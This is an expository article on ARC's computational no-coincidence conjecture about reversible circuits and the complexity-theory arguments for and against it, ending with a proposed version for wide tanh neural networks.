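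Property P avoids this difficulty because it concerns only inputs whose last n bits are 0. ARC does not spell out the construction, but the last n wires can serve as the spare wires if n is large enough to give each gate of C its own wire and leave one more as a target. The reversible circuit writes the result of each gate onto that gate's wire and flips the target if C's output is 0. It then repeats the steps before the flip in reverse order, which returns the gate wires to 0. If the input begins with x and ends in n zeros, the output also ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1.

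The eight-clause formula takes 26 ordinary gates, so it needs 26 work wires and one target wire. This gives n = 27, or 81 wires in all, and the reversible circuit has 26 + 1 + 26 = 53 gates.

### Why 99% is so different from 100%

Suppose V never accepted a circuit lacking P. One could then certify that a formula is unsatisfiable by translating it into a reversible circuit and giving the advice that makes V accept that circuit. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every circuit with P has a short certificate of P that V can check.

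The argument still works if V needs to be correct only on circuits that ARC's random process can produce. ARC's circuits have n² layers of n gates, and one of the 40,320 possible gates does nothing. For the eight-clause formula, n = 27, so there are 729 layers. We can put each of the 53 gates in its own layer and fill every other position with the gate that does nothing. ARC's process produces this circuit with positive but tiny probability, so a V that is correct on 100% of random circuits must be correct on this one.

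"100%" cannot mean all random circuits, though, because some of them have P and V must accept those. The errorless version therefore has to require V to reject every random circuit that lacks P. With 99%, it hardly matters whether the requirement covers all random circuits or only those that lack P, as long as P is rare. But if exactly 1% of the circuits in some distribution had P, V would have to reject all the others to reject 99% overall.

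Hilton explained that ARC believes the 99% version but not the 100% version because 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. In a long random string of bits, for example, the proportion of 0s is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, but a few strings fall outside that range. In the 100% version, V has to determine whether each circuit has P. In the 99% version, V only has to detect some departure from randomness that could cause P, and it can reject every circuit that looks random. Hilton suggested that V might begin by flagging any circuit whose proportions of different gates are far from typical.

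This check alone is enough for the circuits used to prove coNP-hardness. In the example with n = 27, the circuit has 19,683 gates, of which 19,630 do nothing. A random circuit of that size contains fewer than one such gate on average, so V can accept the circuit without finding out whether the formula is satisfiable. These circuits show that an errorless V would imply NP = coNP, but they are not counterexamples to the conjecture. A counterexample would need circuits that have P but no departure from randomness that V could check, even with advice. Cryptography is an obvious place to look for such circuits.

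If NP = coNP, then the conjecture holds, at least in the version that counts only circuits lacking property P. As *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out, disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP (where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time). Nobody has shown that the conjecture would imply anything about NP and coNP if it were true.

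### De Bona's amplification argument

Glauber de Bona wrote that post in March 2025, a month after ARC published the conjecture. He started from the weak form, in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that lack P, and argued that with one extra assumption it implies stronger versions, in which V's error rate is as small as one likes.

Suppose that V₀ is a verifier that satisfies the weak form. Call a circuit a false positive if it lacks P but some advice makes V₀ accept it. False positives make up at most 1% of the random circuits lacking P. De Bona uses V₀ to build a stricter verifier:

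1. Recognising a false positive is an NP problem. The certificate consists of the advice that makes V₀ accept the circuit and a zero pair, which shows that the circuit lacks P.
2. Recognising that a circuit lacks P is NP-complete. So there is a polynomial-time translation f₀ such that the circuit f₀(C) lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.
3. The new verifier, V₁, receives two advice strings. It accepts C if V₀ accepts C with one of them and f₀(C) with the other.

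If a circuit C has P, it is not a false positive, so its translation f₀(C) also has P, and V₁ accepts C given the right advice. If C is a false positive, then f₀(C) lacks P, so V₁ accepts C only if f₀(C) is also a false positive. If the translated circuits behaved like random circuits lacking P, at most 1% of them would be false positives, and the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%.

De Bona assumes much less, and calls his assumption reduction-regularity. He assumes that if an NP problem L consists of at most 1% of the circuits that lack P, then some polynomial-time translation from L to the circuits lacking P sends at least a fraction δ of the circuits in L to circuits outside L, where δ > 0 is the same for every L. Applied to the false positives, this means that V₁ rejects at least a fraction δ of them.

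The error rate of V₁ is then at most 1% × (1 − δ). De Bona repeats the construction with the remaining false positives and a new translation, which gives V₂, and so on. After m rounds the error rate is at most

1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ,

so the number of rounds needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to log(1/ε).

Each round makes the verifier slower, because it must run the previous verifier on a translated circuit, which may be much larger than the original. If the translation turns a circuit of size s into one of size s^γ, each round raises the bound on the running time to the power γ. With δ = 1/2 and γ = 2, ten rounds reduce the error rate by a factor of 1,024, to about 1 in 100,000, but increase a running time of s³ to s³⁰⁷². This is still polynomial in s for any fixed error rate ε, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε. De Bona concludes that the running time might increase exponentially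 with 1/ε. This estimate depends on every translation having the same γ, although each one deals with a more complicated problem than the last.

De Bona finds reduction-regularity reasonable but sees how it could fail. All false positives have some structure that V₀ accepts, and a translation might preserve that structure, turning each false positive into another one. He suggests translating the problem into satisfiability and then back into circuits, which would probably remove the structure.

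The translation from formulas described above gives a reason for doubt because it produces circuits made mostly of gates that do nothing. Neither de Bona nor the ARC researchers who replied to him mention this. If V₀ accepts every circuit with too many such gates, it accepts every translated circuit, and V₁ has the same false positives as V₀. But another translation might produce circuits that look more random, and reduction-regularity requires only one suitable translation.

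### How the cost depends on the error rate

Hilton replied that the amplified version, with resources exponential in 1/ε, seemed plausible to him, so a proof that the original conjecture implies it, with no extra assumption, would not make him much less confident in the conjecture. He did not see why reduction-regularity should be true. Eric Neyman, another researcher at ARC, had also suspected that 1 − ε could replace 99% if the advice or the running time can grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. He reasoned that V has to check more thoroughly when it can flag fewer circuits as non-random.

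De Bona then mentioned an alternative that makes a stronger assumption but needs much less computation. Suppose that in every round the translation sends a fraction δ of the remaining false positives to circuits that V₀ itself rejects. Each round then needs only one more run of V₀, on a newly translated circuit, instead of a run of the whole previous verifier. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and so to log(1/ε).

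Neyman pointed out that if V's running time grew in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is its error rate, V could be made to never make mistakes, because there are only exponentially many circuits. For n = 16, ARC's process can produce about e^64,258 circuits, all equally likely, so a verifier with an error rate below 1 in e^64,258 cannot wrongly accept even one of them. A running time exponential in 1/ε would be impractical at that error rate, but log(1/ε) is only about 64,000, so a running time proportional to it would be manageable. As n increases, the logarithm of the number of circuits grows only slightly faster than the number of gates in each circuit, so V would still run in polynomial time. The conjecture would then imply NP = coNP, making the two equivalent.

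Neyman thought it unlikely that there is a fairly easy proof that the two statements are equivalent. De Bona answered that the low complexity also requires a single γ to cover all the translations, an assumption he called quite optimistic. If the complexity of the translations grows fast enough from round to round, the total is again exponential in 1/ε.

Neyman also suspected that V could reject all but an exponentially small fraction (in n) of random circuits. This is still far from the errorless version. For n = 16, a fraction of 2⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000, would still allow an enormous number of false positives among e^64,258 circuits.

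### Short certificates for random instances

ARC says its conjecture resembles many others in complexity theory, which it does not name, but it believes this way of weakening NP = coNP is new. The comparisons below are inferred from the definitions and do not come from ARC or the works discussed.

The survey *Average-Case Complexity* distinguishes errorless algorithms, which may fail to answer on some inputs but never answer wrongly, from heuristic algorithms, which may answer wrongly on a small fraction of inputs. Certificates can be relaxed in the same two ways, by allowing some true claims to lack a certificate or some false claims to have one.

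| Statement | Claim to certify | True claims that must have a certificate | False claims that may have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP = coNP | A formula is unsatisfiable | All | None |
| Random 3-SAT has short refutations | A formula is unsatisfiable | Almost all, for random formulas | None |
| A test breaks a demi-bits generator | A string is not an output | A noticeable fraction | None |
| ARC's conjecture | A circuit has P | All | At most 1% of random circuits |

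The closest match to ARC's choice to let V accept a few random circuits lacking P is in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (2009). Hirsch and Itsykson study procedures for recognising tautologies, which are formulas that every assignment makes true. These procedures may accept a small number of false "theorems", measured by a distribution over formulas that are not tautologies. They prove that an optimal procedure of this kind exists, whereas many researchers conjecture that no optimal proof system exists when errors are forbidden. Optimal only means that no rival does much better, so the procedure may still be slow, but the no-coincidence conjecture requires V to run in polynomial time once it has the advice.

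#### Refuting random formulas

Research on random 3-SAT relaxes the other requirement by looking for short witnesses of unsatisfiability for most formulas rather than all. A random 3-SAT formula has N variables and a chosen number of random three-variable clauses. Above about 4.27 clauses per variable, a large random formula is almost always unsatisfiable. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that most random formulas with at least on the order of N^1.4 clauses have such a witness, according to *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011). The best algorithms listed there for refuting formulas without being given a witness need about N^1.5 clauses.

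The witness works by counting true entries, where an entry is a variable or its negation. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula. In a random formula, each variable appears about equally often with and without a NOT, so a clause has about 1.5 true entries on average. A similar check on pairs of entries shows that at most about three quarters of the clauses contain both a true entry and a false one. No clause has zero true entries, so about a quarter of the clauses must have three. Nearly all the rest must then have exactly one to keep the average at 1.5. Almost every clause therefore has an odd number of true entries. *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) credits this connection to Feige.

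The witness then lists many small groups whose clauses cannot all have an odd number of true entries. One such group is (a, b, c), (a, d, e), (b, d, f) and (NOT c, e, f). The entries a, b, d, e and f each appear twice, and exactly one of c and NOT c is true, so the total number of true entries is odd. If each of the four clauses had an odd number of true entries, the total would be even. With enough such groups, every assignment gives too many clauses an even number of true entries to satisfy the formula.

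This bears on a worry in *refuting NCP*, which points out that unsatisfiable random formulas usually need exponentially long refutations, though other kinds of proof might be shorter. The known lower bound is for resolution, a simple proof system, and covers formulas with somewhat fewer than N^1.5 clauses. Formulas with N^1.45 clauses therefore have no short resolution proofs, but most have short witnesses based on counting true entries. The conjecture does not specify the language of the advice, so a lower bound for one proof system would not refute it.

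Sparser random formulas might have no short witnesses at all, but that would not be a problem for ARC. A formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 random clauses has about 10⁻⁴⁷ satisfying assignments on average, so we should expect it to be unsatisfiable, and the no-coincidence principle does not require a reason. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) reports that witnesses of Feige, Kim and Ofek's type exist even at a constant 19 clauses per variable, but are probably very difficult to construct.

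#### Generators that resist nondeterministic tests

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one. Steven Rudich asked in 1997 whether a generator could resist nondeterministic tests, which, like V, may receive advice. Tzameret and Zhang (2023) explain in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness* that a test can always recognise the generator's outputs by taking the seed as advice and running the generator, so Rudich required the test to certify that a string is not an output.

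A generator produces demi-bits if no nondeterministic test of less than exponential size can accept a noticeable fraction of all strings while rejecting every output. It produces super-bits, which are stronger, if no nondeterministic test of that size can accept a noticeably larger fraction of all strings than of outputs. Nobody has proved that either kind exists. Rudich conjectured that one can build super-bits from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Tzameret and Zhang solved one of his open problems by showing how to stretch a generator with one extra demi-bit into one with n^c extra demi-bits, for any c below 1.

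*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) shows that if demi-bits exist, no efficient nondeterministic algorithm can solve the general problem of finding a string that a given circuit never outputs. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) starts from a generator for which a proof system cannot efficiently certify a noticeable fraction of non-outputs. It shows that keeping a random subset of the generator's output bits gives, with constant probability, a generator for which the proof system cannot efficiently certify any non-output.

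Property P, like the claim that a generator misses a given string, is a claim that something is not an output. It holds when no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A generator has far fewer seeds than possible outputs, so it misses almost every string. But a circuit in the conjecture has far more relevant inputs than possible endings, so one would expect it to produce every ending many times. If demi-bits exist, unsurprising claims that a generator misses a string can lack short certificates, which is compatible with the conjecture.

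V can also use the trick that Rudich had to rule out. Suppose that an efficient generator produces only circuits with P, scrambled to look random. V can take the seed as advice, run the generator and check that it gets the same circuit. This check adds no false positives, because every circuit the generator produces has P. For example, one can build circuits with no zero pairs from pseudorandom shuffles, and V can take the keys to the shuffles as advice. So no single efficient generator can refute the conjecture, however well it hides the structure of its circuits. A counterexample would need circuits with P that no efficient process generates, or an infinite series of generators that no single polynomial-time verifier could cover.

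## Arguments that the conjecture is true or false

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Most of the public argument about it took place in the online discussion after ARC's post. Readers gave general reasons to expect coincidences without causes, and ARC's researchers replied.

### The case for the conjecture

The main argument for the conjecture compares e^(−2ⁿ) with the number of circuits. If random circuits behave like random permutations, ARC's distribution contains too few circuits to expect any to have P by luck once n reaches 16. The expected number of such circuits is about e^(−1,280) for n = 16 and e^(−53,400) for n = 17, and adding up all larger sizes barely changes the total. This answers one reader's objection that a universe with enough chances for a coincidence will eventually get lucky. Luck would refute the conjecture only if it produced infinitely many circuits with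 P, because V could contain a list of any finite number.

Another reader asked why a circuit drawn uniformly from all the depth-n reversible circuits with P should have a short heuristic argument for P. Neyman replied that ARC had experimented with small reversible circuits, and that those sampled this way had "very obvious structure" that was visible from looking at the circuit. ARC published nothing else about these experiments, including the sizes of the circuits and how many it sampled. Vaintrob gives a second-hand account of what may be the same work. He understood that David Matolcsi, then a researcher at ARC, had sampled many circuits by brute force and found that simple surprising properties tended to have explanations.

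A rough calculation suggests that the result depends heavily on depth. One obvious reason for a circuit to have P is that it carries one of the last n input bits through, perhaps from wire to wire, and outputs it flipped on one of the last n wires. A random gate sends a given bit, intact or flipped, to one of its three outputs with probability 3/35. With n = 5 and five layers, about 1 circuit in 260,000 has this structure, whereas about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁴ would have P by chance. The chance figure is rough because five layers hardly mix 15 wires. Nearly every sampled circuit with P should therefore have an obvious reason for it, as Neyman reported. With 25 layers, the number in ARC's distribution, only about 1 circuit in 6 × 10²⁶ has the structure, so far more circuits would have P by chance than because of this structure.

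Small shallow circuits are a weak test of the conjecture. Neyman said that the experiments left the question open for large circuits, where ARC relies on the counting argument. Sampling also finds only the most common ways a circuit can have property P, while the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including rare ones.

ARC's other evidence comes from mathematics in general. Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that ARC's researchers looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could almost always find a heuristic explanation that did not seem much more complex than the statement itself. He was unsure about two theorems, the one that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6 and Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares.

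The Hadamard conjecture worried him more. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the conjecture says that one exists for every size divisible by 4. For size 100 there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible tables and 4,950 pairs of rows, and each pair has about an 8% chance of agreeing in exactly half its positions. If the pairs were independent, we would expect about 10⁻²⁴³⁰ Hadamard matrices. Correcting for parity doubles the chance for most pairs, but only raises the expected number to about 10⁻⁹⁷⁰. Yet mathematicians have constructed a Hadamard matrix for every multiple of 4 up to 664.

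ARC's researchers found no simple argument for the general pattern. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is now more or less committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation everyone has missed. He finds the general principle "dubious", though somewhat plausible. The example counts more against the informal principle than against the circuit conjecture, because the circuit conjecture allows different advice for every circuit, and each Hadamard matrix can be verified by checking its rows, so it serves as its own certificate.

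### Gödel's speed-up theorem

One critic called the general no-coincidence principle almost certainly false and saw no reason to think ARC's version was any more plausible. He pointed out that some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before breaking, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. He argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

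His example of a pattern that breaks late was Skewes's number. For every x checked so far, there are fewer primes up to x than a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts. Littlewood showed that the order reverses infinitely often, but the first reversal is probably near 10³¹⁶. This pattern has a short explanation, the same one as Chebyshev's bias. The formula estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, so the primes alone usually fall short. The explanation also allows for reversals, because random-looking fluctuations in the primes are occasionally large enough to cancel the shortfall.

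Gödel's speed-up theorem shows that some short statements have only very long proofs. One example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" in some formal system. If it had such a proof, it would be false, so if the system is sound, no such proof exists and the sentence is true. The system can prove it by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and finding that none is a proof, but any proof must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

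ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that the conjecture does not include any particular proof system. V only has to distinguish circuits that might have P from random ones. In the Gödel example, the explanation takes a few sentences even though the formal proof is enormous. Hilton also cited a paper by the mathematician John Conway, who calls a statement "probvious" if it has a convincing heuristic argument but perhaps no proof. Conway discusses a rule that sends 2k to 3k, 4k + 1 to 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 to 3k − 1. Starting from 8, the sequence begins 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45. Even numbers grow by a factor of 3/2 and odd numbers shrink to about 3/4 of their size, so if the two are equally common, each pair of steps multiplies the number by about 9/8. The sequence should therefore grow forever and never return to 8, but nobody knows how to prove it.

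The critic answered that any system of heuristic reasoning will have a Gödel sentence, which will look like a coincidence within that system. The corresponding circuit C would treat part of its input as advice and run V on C itself with that advice. If V accepts, C leaves the input unchanged, and if V rejects, C flips the last n bits. If some advice makes V accept, C has a zero pair and lacks P. If none does, C has P and V fails to accept it. V can therefore meet the first condition only by accepting C, even though C then lacks P.

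This would rule out a verifier that may never make a mistake, but ARC's verifier may accept some circuits that lack P, so one more false positive is allowed. There is also an obstacle to building such a circuit. If V takes s² steps on a circuit with s gates, that circuit is too small to run V in full on itself. Without this obstacle, the same construction would prove NP ≠ coNP.

### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

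The same critic also cited Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who argues that many simple processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their behavior faster than by running them. On this view, most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true". The critic's example was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. If someone picks an arbitrary automaton that takes 15,000 bits to describe, runs it for 15,000 steps and sees that it has not stopped, there may be no further explanation. He thought mathematicians find reasons so often only because they choose to study beautiful objects such as π.

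Hilton replied that ARC wants to use a statement's complexity in place of mathematical taste. There are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of 15,000 bits, so even a property with odds of 1 in 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ should hold for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them by chance. An arbitrary automaton that runs for a long time is therefore much less surprising than a large circuit with P, which we would not expect to exist at all.

The critic had also predicted that some systems resembling the Collatz problem would violate the principle. In that problem, one repeatedly halves a number x if it is even and replaces it with 3x + 1 if it is odd. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. By a simple estimate, about two halvings follow each odd number on average, so the sequence shrinks to about 3/4 of its size per odd number. Most starting numbers should therefore fall to small values, and the conjecture, if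 true, is not an outrageous coincidence.

Irreducible facts about circuits can exist even if the conjecture is true. For example, whether a particular circuit that ignores its first n wires has P may be irreducible, but V can accept all such circuits without determining whether they have P. A stronger version of the objection would need a circuit that is irreducible in a different sense, where no identifiable feature makes P more likely but all 2²ⁿ separate checks still come out the same way, so that the circuit has P.

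### Circuits that hide their reasons

Cryptography is a more specific threat, because cryptographers deliberately build objects whose structure nobody can find. For example, they try to obfuscate programs, which means rewriting them so that they do the same thing but nobody can work out how. Canetti and colleagues suggest doing this for reversible circuits by repeatedly replacing small pieces with randomly chosen equivalent pieces. If this works, it could turn a circuit C₀ that just flips its last wire into a circuit C that looks like random gates but still has P.

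This does not refute the conjecture, because the advice can contain C₀ and a record of the random choices, just as it can contain a generator's seed. Suppose the process makes a million replacements and each takes about 30 bits to record, most of which specify where in the circuit the replacement goes. The advice is then about 30 million bits long, plus the description of C₀. V checks that C₀ flips its last wire, repeats the million replacements, and confirms that the result is C. Since every replacement preserves what the circuit does, these checks prove that C has P. The obfuscation makes the advice hard to find, but the conjecture requires only that it exist.

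V can accept formal proofs of P as one kind of advice, and a proof can describe how a circuit was scrambled and why the scrambling preserves P. V therefore does not have to be designed for any particular scrambling method. A circuit with a short proof of P cannot be a counterexample, however hard the proof is to find.

Obfuscated circuits are slightly harder to deal with when the original circuit has only a statistical reason for P. Suppose C₀ ignores its first n wires and happens to have P. The advice again contains C₀ and the random choices, but 63% of circuits that ignore those wires lack P, and V will also accept scrambled versions of them. These false positives must be rare among random circuits. Scrambling doesn't change what a circuit does, so they all leave the first n bits unchanged on every input. In ARC's distribution, the output for any one input is uniformly random, so a random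 circuit leaves the first n bits of that input unchanged with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The false positives therefore make up at most 2⁻ⁿ of all circuits, which is below 1% for n = 7 or more.

The defence relies on the scrambling taking polynomial time. Suppose instead that someone lists every circuit of a certain size that computes the same function as C₀ and picks one at random. There might be no short series of replacements from C₀ to the chosen circuit, and because comparing circuits is coNP-hard, there might be no other short proof that they agree. If the conjecture is true, V must still accept the chosen circuit on some advice. It is not obvious what that advice could be, though no one has shown that such circuits lack it.

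### What a refutation needs

A refutation has to show that every polynomial-time verifier that accepts all circuits with P, given suitable advice of polynomial length, also accepts more than 1% of random circuits at infinitely many sizes. Finitely many sizes are not enough, because a verifier can handle those by trying all the inputs. Finding one circuit with P that a particular verifier rejects is not enough either, since another verifier could accept it.

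The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some coNP set contains at least 99% of random circuits and no circuit with P. The set consists of the circuits that V rejects whatever the advice. It is in coNP because advice that makes V accept a circuit is a short certificate that the circuit is not in the set. A disproof would have to show that every coNP set that large contains a circuit with P.

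Tzameret and Zhang describe a similar object called a hitting set generator, whose outputs include a member of every sufficiently large set of a given kind. They note that demi-bits, the generators that resist tests with advice, amount to hitting set generators for NP sets. Refuting ARC's conjecture would require a hitting set generator for coNP sets. No efficient one exists, because the strings that a generator never outputs form a large coNP set.

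The way around this is a generator that is too slow for V to run. When a test can't afford to rerun the generator, Tzameret and Zhang explain, a generator can be pseudorandom in the ordinary sense even against tests with advice. Klivans and van Melkebeek, and Shaltiel and Umans, developed the theory of such generators. To refute the conjecture in this way, one would need the following for every exponent k:

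- a generator whose outputs are all circuits with P;
- a guarantee that no test running in sᵏ steps, even with advice, can distinguish these circuits from random ones, where s is the size of the circuit.

The conjecture would be false if, for every k, there were a generator whose circuits all have P but can't be distinguished from random circuits by any verifier V running within sᵏ steps. If such a V accepted all of the generator's circuits, it would also have to accept nearly all random ones. Existing theory addresses how to make circuits hard to distinguish from random, but no known method does this while also ensuring P. The obvious ways of ensuring P, such as flipping a wire and scrambling the result, leave a short proof that V could check.

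ARC accepts that a flaw in how it stated the conjecture could also make it false for a reason unrelated to explanations. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as a clever verifier that succeeds by sampling and ignores the circuit's structure. In that case, ARC would want to revise the statement.

### Westover's attempts

Alek Westover, who wrote the informal notes on ARC's drafts, tried to find a refutation. He expected the principle to hold for many "squishy systems" (roughly, compressible ones) for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. A friend with expertise in complexity theory thought ARC was basically trying to prove something much stronger, and Westover was fairly sympathetic to that view.

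After he dropped his first attempts, which used properties that were merely uncommon, he had the opposite difficulty, because the principle now seemed trivially true. If the expected number of objects with a property is far below 1, then it seems that no object has it and there is nothing to explain. But that estimate is only heuristic, and the conjecture is about the circuits that have P despite it.

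Westover went on to look for cleaner examples:

- **Planted cliques.** A clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to each other, and a large one is very unlikely in a random graph. If someone has planted one, the advice can simply list its vertices.
- **Sums of products.** Take a list of random numbers, each 1 or −1, and add up the products of certain chosen pairs. A list that gives a sum many standard deviations above average would call for an explanation. Westover had not checked whether this version was trivial, and as he describes it V could do the sum itself.
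- **The size of a set.** Suppose a set has either at least k elements or at most k/2, and a prover wants to show that it is large. The prover writes out k elements in order. The verifier reads the middle one, picks the left or right half at random, reads the middle of that half, and continues in this way, checking that each entry belongs to the set and is in the right order. If the set has at most k/2 elements, then by the time one position remains there is on average at most half an element that could fill it. The verifier therefore catches a cheating prover at least half the time, after reading only about log₂ k entries.

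Westover dismissed his own variant of the triangle problem because it required showing that something exists, as does showing that a graph contains a clique or that a set is large. He also considered a question about distinguishing two kinds of graph, but decided it was probably not interesting enough to help refine or refute the principle. He wrote down a version of the reversible-circuit conjecture too, but found it annoying to work with and wanted a cleaner one. None of his attempts produced a family of circuits with P that lacked advice, so they don't change the conjecture's status.

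### Whether a proof or disproof is possible

ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that those axioms can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that luck never gives P to infinitely many circuits without structure. The counting argument makes that extremely unlikely, but ARC expects that nobody can rule it out, much as nobody can rule out that the digits of π eventually become all 0s and 1s. (The difference is that for π there may be a proof that nobody has found yet.)

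ARC still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works. A claim that a particular verifier V works, with explicit limits on its running time and advice, can be refuted if it is false, because a long enough calculation would find either a circuit with P that has no suitable advice or a size at which V accepts too many random circuits. So if ZFC cannot refute the claim, it is true. The same reasoning applies to Goldbach's conjecture, which a single even number could refute. It does not apply to the no-coincidence conjecture itself, which says only that some verifier works, because showing that one verifier fails does not rule out the others.

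One reader argued that nobody could prove a counterexample either. A counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits with P whose advice has to grow faster than any polynomial. To establish it, someone would have to prove that every circuit in the family has P. But that proof has a fixed length, so with minor changes it could serve as the advice for every circuit, and the family would not be a counterexample.

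Neyman called this an interesting point but thought that it ruled out only constructive disproofs. Someone might show, without identifying the circuit, that every V misses some circuit that has property P. The reader's argument has another gap, since the advice must also convince V that the circuit belongs to the family. That is easy if an efficient procedure generates the family, but may be impossible if membership depends on an exponentially long search.

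An unconditional disproof of the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, so a more realistic goal for a sceptic is to disprove it under an assumption that most cryptographers already accept. Nobody has published such a conditional disproof.

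## A version of the conjecture for neural networks

ARC stated its conjecture for reversible circuits, but it wants explanations of neural networks. Restating the conjecture for networks requires random networks that behave like random functions, because otherwise there is no way to say which properties would be coincidences. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025, revised January 2026), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin worked out which networks qualify and proposed a conjecture about them.

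They study networks at initialisation, when the weights are random and training has not begun. Many common networks fail the test even then. Deep random ReLU networks give nearly the same output for every input, like the deep random circuits that made ARC's first version trivial.

### The networks and their weights

The networks are MLPs with n neurons in every layer and an activation function σ. Here, a layer's values are the numbers its weight matrix produces before σ acts on them, and the last layer's values are the network's outputs.

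The weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance C_W/n, where C_W is a constant to choose. If C_W is too small, the numbers shrink towards 0 from layer to layer, and if it is too large, they usually grow. Dunbar and Aaronson choose the value that keeps their variance at 1, which they call critical. They scale the inputs so that the squares of the entries average 1, which is already true of any list of 1s and −1s. The first layer then needs C_W = 1, and every later layer needs

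C_W = 1/E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard normal variable (mean 0 and variance 1). ReLU turns half of the values into 0, so E[σ(z)²] = 1/2 and C_W = 2. This is Kaiming initialisation, a common choice in practice. For tanh, E[σ(z)²] is about 0.394, so C_W is about 2.54.

### How correlation passes from one layer to the next

If a network behaves like a random function, its outputs for two different inputs should be independent. In the first layer, a neuron's values for inputs x and y have correlation

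k = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)/n,

taken over the random choice of weights. Two lists of 100 signs that differ in 25 places, for example, have k = 0.5.

In a very wide network, a neuron's values for x and y are jointly normal, so the correlation in one layer determines the correlation in the next. If it is k in one layer, then in the next it is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)]/E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. The correlation after many layers comes from applying C again and again.

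Hermite polynomials make C easier to understand. The first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The average product of the mth polynomial in z₁ and a different one in z₂ is 0, and the average product of the mth in both is m! × kᵐ. Writing σ as a sum of these polynomials with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on gives

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …)/E[σ(z)²].

The coefficients are all non-negative and add up to 1. So C(1) = 1, as it must, because identical inputs always give identical values.

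The activation function z² − 1 is a Hermite polynomial, so only one term remains and C(k) = k². A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.0625, then 0.0039. For ReLU, a₀ is the average of ReLU(z), which is 1/√(2π), so C(0) = (1/2π)/(1/2) = 1/π, or about 0.32. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have correlation 0.32 after one layer, then 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68. After 50 layers it is about 0.99.

The table compares four activation functions, starting from a correlation of 0.5. The shifted ReLU is ReLU(z) − 1/√(2π), which has an average of 0.

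| Activation | Average of σ(z) | C_W | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.40 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |
| tanh | 0 | 2.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0 |
| z² − 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0 |

### The theorem

Dunbar and Aaronson's main theorem assumes the critical weight variance and a fixed set of inputs, none of them a multiple of another. The correlations between different inputs then decay exponentially with depth if and only if σ is nonlinear and E[σ(z)] = 0 for standard normal z. If this mean is not zero, the correlations approach a positive limit instead.

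The proof uses the formula for C. Since a₀ is the mean of σ(z), C(0) = a₀²/E[σ(z)²]. If the mean is not zero, C(0) is positive, and even uncorrelated inputs become correlated in the next layer. If the mean is zero, then C(0) = 0 and C(1) = 1. Because the coefficients are non-negative, C curves upwards between these points and lies below the line joining them. Each layer therefore reduces every correlation between 0 and 1. Once a correlation is small, each layer multiplies it by about a₁²/E[σ(z)²], which is less than 1, so the decay is exponential. Negative correlations also move towards 0.

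The theorem requires σ to be nonlinear because σ(z) = z has zero mean but gives C(k) = k, which leaves every correlation unchanged. The function z + 1, which counts as nonlinear in the paper because of the added constant, gives C(k) = (k + 1)/2 and drives every correlation towards 1.

Subtracting the mean from an activation function is enough to meet the condition, but how fast correlations decay depends on the function. Each layer multiplies small correlations by about 0.73 for the shifted ReLU and 0.93 for tanh, so a tenfold reduction takes 32 layers with tanh.

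### The conjecture for tanh networks

The paper's conjecture concerns tanh networks of width n, with normally distributed weights and a depth proportional to log n. The inputs are all 2ⁿ lists of n signs, each 1 or −1. Call a network's property Q if none of these inputs gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that:

1. For every network with Q, some advice of length polynomial in the size of the network makes V accept.
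2. For 99% of random networks, no advice makes V accept.

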